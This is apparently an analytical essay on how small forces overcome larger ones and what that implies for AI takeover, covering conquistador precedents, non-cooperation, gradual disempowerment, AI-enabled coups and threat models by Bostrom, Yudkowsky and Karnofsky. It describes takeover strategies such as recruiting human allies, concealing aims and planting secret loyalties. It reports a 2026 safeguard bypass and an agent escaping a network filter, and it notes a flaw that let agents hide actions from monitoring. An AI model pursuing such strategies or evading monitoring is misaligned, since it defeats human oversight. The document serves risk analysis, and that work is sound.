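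In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) raised three objections to this theory. First, strong states often behave as if a distant war were vital to them. Britain, for example, fought two tiny republics in southern Africa because it believed its route to India, and therefore its empire, depended on the Cape. Second, the theory doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly and others drag on. Third, if a large gap in power always produced the same gap in resolve, weak states should have won about equally often in every period, but they have won increasingly often.

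His own explanation is that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. The strong side can attack the enemy's forces directly, or it can use "barbarism", meaning deliberate violence against civilians and prisoners. The weak side can defend itself directly or turn to guerrilla warfare. When both sides fight directly, or both indirectly, the strong side should win. But a conventional army chasing guerrillas may use up its strength without ever defeating them. In his data, strong sides won 76 percent of the wars where the approaches matched and only 37 percent of those where they differed.

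Arreguín-Toft's book *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), which developed the article, covers 200 wars from 1800 to 2003. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and included wars in which one side had at least ten times as much power as the other. Because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, he then halved the strong side's figure, which lowered the threshold to five to one. The strong side won 71.5 percent of the wars.

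| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The fall after 1950 may be due to chance. It amounts to 21 victories instead of 28, and if the odds had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The decline over the whole two centuries is much too large for chance to explain. Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that colonial wars may be a special case, but argues that a theory based on relative power should still explain them.

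His measure of power exaggerates the gap between the sides because it multiplies population by number of soldiers. A state with 3.2 times as many of each as its enemy counts as about ten times as powerful. Many people would call such a war unequal but would not be astonished if the smaller side won. The measure also leaves out wealth and technology, which Beckley's index is at least meant to capture.

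The number of victories depends on when the outcomes are judged. The strong side won 141 of the 198 wars in the four periods. The overall figure of 71.5 percent, or 143 wars out of 200, also includes the American-led invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and is correct only if both count as victories for the strong side. However, the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

Strategy also explains less of the decline than Arreguín-Toft's argument suggests. If his two success rates hold for the whole list, only about one war in nine can have involved opposite approaches. Even if all of those wars took place after 1950, the strong should have won about 55 percent of the wars in that period, more than they actually did. The spread of modern rifles and of nationalism, which he discusses as rival explanations, may account for some of the rest. It is also difficult to classify a whole war by one strategy.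 North Vietnam, for example, supported guerrillas for years but took Saigon in 1975 with tanks.

Arreguín-Toft's list of wars omits two kinds of conflict that matter for AI. A weak side that expects to lose may give in without a fight, so the strong get their way more often than a list of wars can show. The list also leaves out the few wars in which the balance of forces became much more equal during the fighting, so it would exclude a war in which a small force grew by winning over its enemy's subjects.

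Many of the remaining victories were over a foreign power that could withdraw. The Americans left Vietnam and the Soviets left Afghanistan because they had come to have more to lose by staying than by leaving. An AI that had openly tried to seize power might expect people to shut it down if it stopped, so it could have as much at stake as they did. Mack's explanation would then give people much less reason for hope.

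### Small forces that took over large societies

Some small forces have conquered societies thousands of times their size. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that an AI might do the same, using three cases from the early sixteenth century. He was responding to people who thought an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined.

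| Commander | European troops | Opponents | Local circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at landing | Aztec empire of several million people | Subject peoples and rivals who resented Aztec rule; smallpox from 1520 |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec one | Civil war and an epidemic already under way |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Port cities and much richer states behind them | Conflicts between local rulers; no epidemic |

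Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force to arrest him, Cortés defeated it, though it was twice the size of his own, and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital then rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. Cortés took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and returned the next year with an enormous local army. Pizarro also captured an emperor, Atahualpa, and gave orders through him for months before killing him and ruling through others.

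Spanish steel, horses and guns helped, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of meeting and conquering unfamiliar peoples. The Portuguese had spent most of a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, while Atahualpa had never met a European.

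In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from later that year, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a "diplomatic process". A conqueror wins a small fight, some of the losers join him, and he uses them in the next one. People obey him partly because they expect others to, so each victory makes him a more obvious person to follow. An AI that began with a few human allies could gain more in the same way. Kokotajlo imagined a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

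The size of Cortés's alliance supports the view that diplomacy was important to his victory over the Aztecs. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. At least 98 percent of his army was therefore local, and the two sides may have been about equal in size, so it is misleading to call this a victory of 1,000 men over an empire.

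Those allies had their own aims. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cites historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to explain that local peoples were hostile to each other and looked for partners against whichever neighbour was strongest. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably think they were using the Spaniards, and for a while they were right. They kept a favoured status after the war, and the Spaniards at first ruled through local elites and the existing tribute system, taking direct control only much later.

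The surviving accounts may also overstate the conquerors' cunning. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers portrayed the conquest as a just war and the local population as childlike. Men who wanted rewards from the Spanish crown also had little reason to credit their allies. Kokotajlo would say that if Cortés was less brilliant than he claimed, the case for worry is stronger, because a small force could succeed without much advantage in skill. But Cortés's force might instead have succeeded because the Aztec empire was about to break up, which would make the example weaker evidence of what a capable outsider can do to a stable society.

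The most common objection to using these cases as precedents is that disease helped the invaders. Smallpox killed many of the defenders of Tenochtitlan, and some historians treat European diseases as the main cause of the conquest. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived after Cortés had taken the emperor captive and fled the city, that it killed his allies too, and that the defenders still fought hard. In Peru the epidemic came before Pizarro and probably helped cause the civil war, since it seems to have killed the previous emperor. Kokotajlo conceded that, if disease did matter, the lesson might be that a moderate advantage is enough in times of chaos. He later read several histories and kept his original view.

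Losing many people can do more damage than the drop in numbers alone, because an army whose commanders have died may be unable to act together. The objection barely applies to the Portuguese case, in which disease played no part. But Afonso had better ships and cannon, and he wanted to control ports rather than whole empires. Controlling ports was a much smaller task than ruling India, although it gave Portugal great influence over trade.

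### How the few got the many on their side

Writers on AI risk also cite conquests and coups from other periods. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company, a British trading firm, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against about 50,000. He had made a secret deal with the opposing commander, Mir Jafar, who kept a large part of the army out of the fight. The company later collected taxes in Bengal and conquered much of India with a mostly Indian army.

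In 1644 Chinese rebels took Beijing, and the emperor killed himself. A Ming general, Wu Sangui, wanted help against the rebels, so he let the Manchus through the Great Wall, and they entered the city. In 1917 the Bolsheviks seized the telephone exchange, bridges and railway stations of the Russian capital while their rivals failed to agree on a response. Seizing these places took days, but keeping control of the country took several years of civil war and an army of millions.

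In most of these cases, the few won by recruiting some of the many or by keeping them divided. Clive and Cortés did both. The Norman conquest of England fits this pattern less well, since the Normans replaced nearly all the English nobility instead of ruling through it. But their army at Hastings was probably about as large as the English one, which had defeated a Norwegian invasion less than three weeks earlier. British settlers in Australia don't fit at all, because they came to outnumber the small and scattered communities whose land they took.

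To follow this pattern, an AI weaker than humanity would need to offer some people a better deal than they expected from one another before the others united. It might find this easier than Cortés did, since it could speak every language and negotiate with thousands of groups at once. Its opponents would also have advantages the Aztecs lacked. They could read about Cortés, talk to each other across the world, and study AI systems for years before any system was strong enough to try this.

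No one has conquered the whole world by recruiting allies. When people raised this, Kokotajlo answered that empires become harder to hold as they grow, because messages take longer to arrive, languages differ and the rulers' own side loses its unity once its enemies are weak and far away. Fast communication would remove some of these limits for an AI. It is harder to say whether its copies or human allies would stay loyal after the first victories. Pizarro's followers soon fought one another, but Spain still kept Peru.

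### The conquests that failed

Famous conquests are a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that brought down empires and forget most of those that failed. A list of the best-known successes would look much the same whether 3 or 90 of every 100 attempts succeeded, so it is evidence that a small force can win, but little evidence of how often it does.

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his examples. He argues that three such successes in one generation, all by invaders from the same part of Europe, are unlikely to be luck, and says he expected to find a third before he had heard of Afonso. He adds that the Spaniards had no long record of failure against comparable states, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. This is a good argument that the invaders had some real advantage. But he was looking for another success when he found Afonso,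 and a search for failures would have turned up several.

Kokotajlo estimated that half a dozen to a dozen conquistador parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea route to its rivals. The Mapuche of southern Chile stayed independent for about three centuries, although the Spaniards had many local allies there too.

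The Mapuche had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture and no capital whose fall would end the war. Cortés and Pizarro could take over a system of command that millions of people already obeyed, whereas in Chile an invader had to defeat or persuade one community after another. For the same reason, a society that runs its army, power grid and government through a single AI system might be easier to seize than one that keeps them separate.

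A low success rate would also be less reassuring if there were many attempts. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. The chances would not be independent if people learned from early failures. Atahualpa seems to have known nothing of what had happened in Mexico eleven years before, but news of a failed AI takeover could reach every government within hours if someone recognised it as an attempt.

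## Power that depends on other people's cooperation

Pizarro governed through the captive Atahualpa for months because Atahualpa's subjects went on obeying him. If they had stopped, holding him would not have given 168 Spaniards control of the empire. Some twenty years later, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that every tyrant depends on obedience in much the same way. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he observed that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anyone else, and gets his spies, soldiers and money from the people he oppresses. La Boétie concluded that they could bring him down without fighting, by withdrawing their support.

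La Boétie thought people keep obeying out of habit and because many of them profit from it. A tyrant has five or six favourites, who have hundreds of people under them, and those hundreds have thousands under them. Everyone in the chain has something to lose. In 1741 the Scottish philosopher David Hume added that rulers have only opinion to support them, since the people they govern are always stronger. He allowed that a despot might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but thought the despot still had to keep the good opinion of the guards who drove them.

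The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a strategy. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he listed the sources of a ruler's power, such as skilled workers, money, a reputation for legitimacy and the ability to punish, and argued that each depends on people's cooperation. He described 198 methods of protest and non-cooperation, including strikes, boycotts and refusing to pay taxes. Arendt's claim that power comes from people acting together belongs to the same tradition.

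However, rulers need only some people's cooperation. A persecuted minority has little cooperation to withhold if the government does not want its labour or its taxes. Rulers can also replace people who refuse. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and the 38th entered the city without him. His refusal would have mattered more if many other commanders had joined him or if nobody else could have done his job.

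### How often non-cooperation works

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent resistance in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Their dataset covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a state. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Campaigns to break away nearly always failed, whether violent or nonviolent.

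Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mostly to numbers. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one, because people who would never join a guerrilla army may be willing to stay home from work. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to have relatives and neighbours in a large and varied crowd, which makes them less willing to carry out orders against it.

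Critics doubt that nonviolence itself explains so much of the success. Rebels may take up arms because a regime is too brutal for anything else to work, in which case they would probably have failed without violence too. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for repression and the type of government, but such adjustments can't capture everything the organisers knew when they chose their methods. A protest movement that the police break up in its first week may also never enter the records. And Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were common in movements that researchers had classed as nonviolent, so stone-throwing and petrol bombs may have contributed to some of the successes.

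Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that their success rate had fallen from a peak of about 65 percent in the 1990s to under 34 percent since 2010, although violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 percent. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population to about 1.3 percent. Chenoweth also attributed the decline to campaigns relying too much on street demonstrations, which put less pressure on a government than a general strike does, and to governments learning to divide and discredit their opponents.

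All these governments depended on human soldiers and officials, so the figures are weak evidence of how a campaign would do against a government that did not. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who doesn't need the strikers' work, and a security robot has no relatives in the crowd to make it hold back, as a human soldier might.

### Two shutdowns in 2026

Advanced AI still depends heavily on human cooperation, as events in 2026 show. On June 9 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using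 either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic tested older and less capable models and found they could identify the same flaws. The government's full reasons remain unclear. Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was not public and that one single-source report linked it to fears about a Chinese group's access to Mythos.

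The Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company had also promised the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

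The officials who signed the order needed Anthropic's managers and engineers to obey, but they did not need to understand the model better than its builders, just as a finance minister does not need to understand taxes better than an adviser. The company obeyed partly because of the government's authority, since it followed a legal order despite disagreeing with the reasons for it. It may also have feared punishment. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a White House official, has said the government would probably use such controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Bachrach and Baratz would classify a threat like that as power rather than authority.

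The order was also easy to enforce because Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive a copy, so the company can cut them off. Even someone who stole a copy would need a data centre to run it. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the order with the attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which failed once people all over the world had copies. An order like this could not have recalled a model that anyone can download.

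*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Aaron Cody, argues that the order still achieved little. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, and in a British government test it had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Cody thinks the order mainly helped OpenAI and deprived American defenders of a good tool. He is probably right that withdrawing one product leaves the capability available if competitors also sell it. But the government could have sent those competitors the same letter, and it soon put pressure on OpenAI too. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted. The company added that this should not become the long-term default.

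By October the government had an unpublished framework for examining new models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

OpenAI's pause in September began inside the company. On September 20, one of its AI agents was training on a search task that used a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried other ways to find the answer and eventually reached a public chatbot service through a gap in the network filter. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI permanently stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools.

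During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it keeps models in isolated environments during research and closely monitors the ones it uses internally.

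In both cases, people with authority over some of the world's most capable AI systems stopped them, and the systems' abilities made no difference. But as far as their actions show, the systems were not trying to stay on. The agent that reached the internet appeared to be looking for an answer to a search question, and there is no sign that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 did anything about the export controls. The events tested whether companies obey governments and employees obey managers, but not whether people could stop a system that had prepared for a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere or winning over some of the staff.

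Being able to stop a system also helps only if someone knows when to. The Straits Times reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

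The shutdowns were also not very disruptive. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it, and OpenAI lost less than two weeks. Companies were not giving up AI development. After an earlier, more limited pause at OpenAI in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their work but neither was stopping. A government would find it much harder to switch off a system that had been running its hospitals and power grid for years, even if it did nothing to resist.

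### When fewer people have to agree

If AI takes over the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, a ruler will need fewer people's consent. Suppose a government has 100 people in equally important posts and needs at least 60 of them to obey before it can carry out an order. Any 41 of them can block the order by refusing. If the government replaces some of them with AI systems that always obey, blocking the order still takes 41 refusals, but they have to come from fewer people.

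| Posts held by obedient AI | Posts held by people | Share of the people who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41% |
| 30 | 70 | 59% |
| 50 | 50 | 82% |
| 59 | 41 | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | They cannot block the order |

In this example, people lose their veto while they still hold 40 percent of the posts. They would keep it longer if a few jobs were both essential and impossible to automate, since a handful of people could then stop everything. The example also assumes that the AI systems obey every order. If 41 of them refused unlawful orders, they could block one that every human official was willing to carry out.

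Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this kind of influence throughout society without any AI trying to seize power. They distinguish explicit ways of keeping institutions working in people's interests, such as voting or boycotting a company, from the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot function without them. They think the implicit influence may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

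Companies need people both as workers and as customers. Pay for work makes up about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, who would then also matter less as customers. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors without it. Workers would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them even easier to replace.

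Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich or get richer but have less and less say in the economy, which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. In "absolute disempowerment", people are incapacitated as well, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy and they can no longer afford necessities.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read, so ideas might come to spread because they suit AI systems, regardless of their effect on people. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended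 up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could spread without a human audience.

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and interpret the law as officials and judges. The historian Charles Tilly argued that European rulers gave their subjects more say partly because the rulers needed their money and military service. AI could provide the tax revenue, watch the population, fight, and draft and apply the laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI in these roles because human officials can be slow or corrupt, and a country that kept relying on them might fall behind its rivals.

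Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lost their incomes, government support, for instance from taxing AI companies and giving everyone a share, would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. Citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its developers intend would not be enough.

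### What oil states can tell us

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

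The evidence on oil is mixed. Norway found oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and it has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, including the years before they had oil, and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had done so since about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and begun to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the comparison fits AI best where the government collects the profits. Most of the income from AI now goes to private companies, so they may become the ones politicians need to please.

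Oil states still need workers. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and by the end of the year Iran had stopped exporting oil. The Shah left the country in January. A government funded by fully automated industries would not have this weakness, so the danger may be greater than the example of oil states suggests.

They may overstate it in another respect. The rulers of several Gulf monarchies spend generously on their citizens while taxing them very little, and the migrants who do most of the work there have no vote. People can therefore be treated well without being needed, and being needed doesn't guarantee them political influence. Pensioners in democracies have a lot of influence because they vote in large numbers, even though most of them no longer work. But they live among younger people who expect to grow old, and under a government that human officials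 still run. Part of a population can thus keep its influence after it stops being useful, but nobody knows whether everyone could do so at once.

### Who would end up with the power

Some critics doubt that everyone could lose. If AI makes companies enormously profitable, the profits should go to shareholders, who can spend them as they like. If people went hungry while factories made goods only for machines, a politician could easily win an election by promising to stop it. On this view, automation would probably make a few people extremely powerful, which would be bad for most of humanity but leave humans in charge.

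A defender of the argument can answer that owners often know little about what their companies do, and would know even less if AI ran them at high speed. An executive who disliked the results could change her own company's behaviour, but it would lose customers to its competitors. This would leave shareholders rich but powerless only if they could no longer replace the management when they wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons for owners to delegate decisions to AI, but fewer reasons to think that owners could not take those decisions back.

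*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The disruption might interrupt that progress, because customers who have lost their jobs buy less, and angry voters can elect governments that block new data centres. A slow process gives people time to object while their objections can still affect the outcome.

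Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Past plotters have needed help from far more people. The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the heads of the KGB and the police. But an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

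Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A head of state or military commander could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every safety test and then turn on the government that bought them.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy, persuade people or hack into computers until they were strong enough to seize power.

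Only the first follows directly from automating the armed forces. The second requires deception that other engineers might notice, and the third requires a large lead over everyone else's AI. In all three, however, the plotters no longer have to persuade many people to take part, so fewer people could refuse or warn others.

The proposed remedies are meant to make refusal possible again. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI that will not help with a coup, to let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and to share their most capable systems with several parties instead of reserving them for a few insiders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the example of the 100 posts, no single person could then count on all the AI systems obeying. A government that wanted a coup might ignore this advice, so the measures would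 have to be in place before it had the means to carry one out.

The plotters would also be taking a risk. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to keep it under control at the same time. A leader who no longer needed his generals might depend completely on the AI, and if it had aims of its own, it would already hold the weapons and offices it needed to pursue them.

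### Whether concentration is a choice

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts much of this picture but denies that it is inevitable. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, he agrees that more computing power produces more intelligence, and that AI will become far more intelligent than people. He worries that the concentration of power, in a few organisations or in AI itself, could be the "default path". But he argues that the amount of intelligence in the world does not determine who controls it. People, institutions and legislators can still decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual freedom.

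Barak's historical example is the computer industry. In the 1960s computers were huge, expensive machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as tools of the military. A group of Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines that would give ordinary people more freedom, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak concedes that AI is currently moving in the opposite direction, towards larger systems in larger data centres. That weakens the comparison, because personal computers depended on chips getting cheaper as well as on what the hobbyists wanted.

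Barak considers the claim that market forces will leave people no choice but to hand control to AI. He replies that the economy is ultimately about what humans value, and that nobody can predict how AI will change this. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the economy follows what humans value only as long as humans do most of the earning and spending. Barak's essay does not address that mechanism, or the problem that an executive who alone refused to hand over control would lose her customers. People may be able to refuse together, but they would need laws or agreements that also bind their competitors.

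He is more persuasive when he disputes the claim that safety requires a government, a careful company or a well-behaved AI to be in charge. He accepts that the risks are real, but notes that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies, to justify taking away people's freedom. He would rather rely on checks and balances than on the good character of a president or a model. The events of June 2026 illustrate the difficulty. The government's power to withdraw a dangerous model is a check on AI companies, but the Cato Institute complains that no specific law limits how the government uses it or requires officials to publish their reasons. The government could also use this power to decide which companies can offer advanced AI and who can use it.

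## How AI threat arguments model concentrated capability

Checks and balances work only between parties of roughly comparable strength. Arguments that AI could take over usually assume that they will break down, but disagree about how. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one project pulling far ahead of its rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI could win by thinking much better than people do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs' numbers would be enough for them to win. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch describe many AI systems taking control without any single winner. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, combines several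 of these ideas.

| Argument | Who holds the capability | Size of the gap | How fast it opens | What humans do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One project, or the AI it builds | Enough for world domination | Hours to years | Rivals neither catch up nor combine in time |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One superhuman AI | Far better thinking than any human group | Fast or slow | Resist without understanding what they face |
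| Karnofsky | Hundreds of millions of copies, then billions | None per copy | Soon after the first human-level AI | Use AI everywhere because it is profitable |
| Christiano | Many systems from many developers | Large in total, with no single leader | Years in 2019, perhaps months by 2026 | Delegate work they can no longer check |
| Critch | Automated companies | Large in total, with no single leader | Years or decades | Compete, and fail to agree on limits |
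| AI Futures Project | One American company's AI, with a Chinese rival close behind | Better than top experts at nearly everything | Months, once AI does the research | Race each other |

### One project far ahead

Bostrom distinguished a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough for world domination) from a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top). That agency could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government. A party with the advantage could create a singleton but might choose not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to rule the world.

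It is doubtful that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking the Soviet Union early. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion in Katja Grace's online reading group, one member thought that an early attack on Soviet cities might have succeeded. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found this hard. A third member said that the United States would hardly have accepted an even chance of destruction, but a less risk-averse AI might.

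Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on how quickly AI improves. In past technology races, the leader was typically between a few months and a few years ahead. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days, a rival a few months behind would have no time to respond. If this took decades, several projects would probably advance together. Bostrom thought that a rise lasting months or years could go either way. *The polarity problem draft* describes the natural expectation that the first power-seeking AI will end up alone if it gains power quickly relative to the time before a second one appears. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Yudkowsky had been warning since the early 2000s of a very fast rise, perhaps lasting only days or hours.

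The reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano, a participant, noted that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another member replied that the team could aim at a smaller target than the whole economy, steal what others produced, or disrupt its opponents' ability to work together. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich AI company's assets than to let it steal theirs. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities changed rapidly.

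AI budgets have grown a great deal since then. A company spending $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the equivalent of $10 trillion, compared with 10,000-fold for a team spending $1 billion.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reported that many people who expected gradual AI progress dismissed the idea that one project could gain a decisive lead. He argued from historical cases that it could, but later found a serious mistake in his argument. Weaker projects could combine against the leader, although the second to tenth most powerful countries rarely combine against the most powerful one.

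### Better thinking

Yudkowsky and Soares care less about how quickly AI surpasses humans than about how far it surpasses them. They describe intelligence as skill at predicting and steering the world. They think humanity against a superhuman AI would be like a human playing chess against the program Stockfish, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

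Comparing a highly capable AI to a chess engine leaves out resources. If Stockfish started with a king and three pawns against a full set of pieces, an ordinary club player would beat it, however well it calculated. A new AI would begin with few resources, while humans would have nearly all the factories, weapons and land.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that chess has fixed rules and no undiscovered pieces. Yudkowsky often gives the example of sending the plans for an air conditioner to the eleventh century. People who built it would still be surprised when cold air came out, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. An AI might likewise defeat people by means they could watch without understanding.

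But an eleventh-century workshop could not have made the compressor or supplied the electricity. Someone with only the knowledge would first have had to build several other industries. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many powerful discoveries remain that an AI could use without its own industrial base. If there are many, better thinking could quickly make up for a shortage of resources, but if there are few, the AI would depend for a long time on people who might notice what it was doing.

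Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a period when an AI lacks overwhelming abilities. Their fictional AI, Sable, begins by concealing its aims and gathering resources with human help, and becomes vastly superhuman only later. Until then, it relies on secrecy and on people's failure to unite as much as on its intelligence.

### Very many ordinary minds

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity even if no single system thought better than a skilled person. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running it takes 10^14 calculations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

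10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computers that trained the AI could do enough calculations to run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Google and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, but only about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats 300 million as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

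Training also takes much less than a year. If it took four months, about 10^7 seconds, the computers would do 10^23 calculations per second, enough to run a billion copies at once. But these figures depend on the assumptions. If the AI needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be a tenth as many copies.

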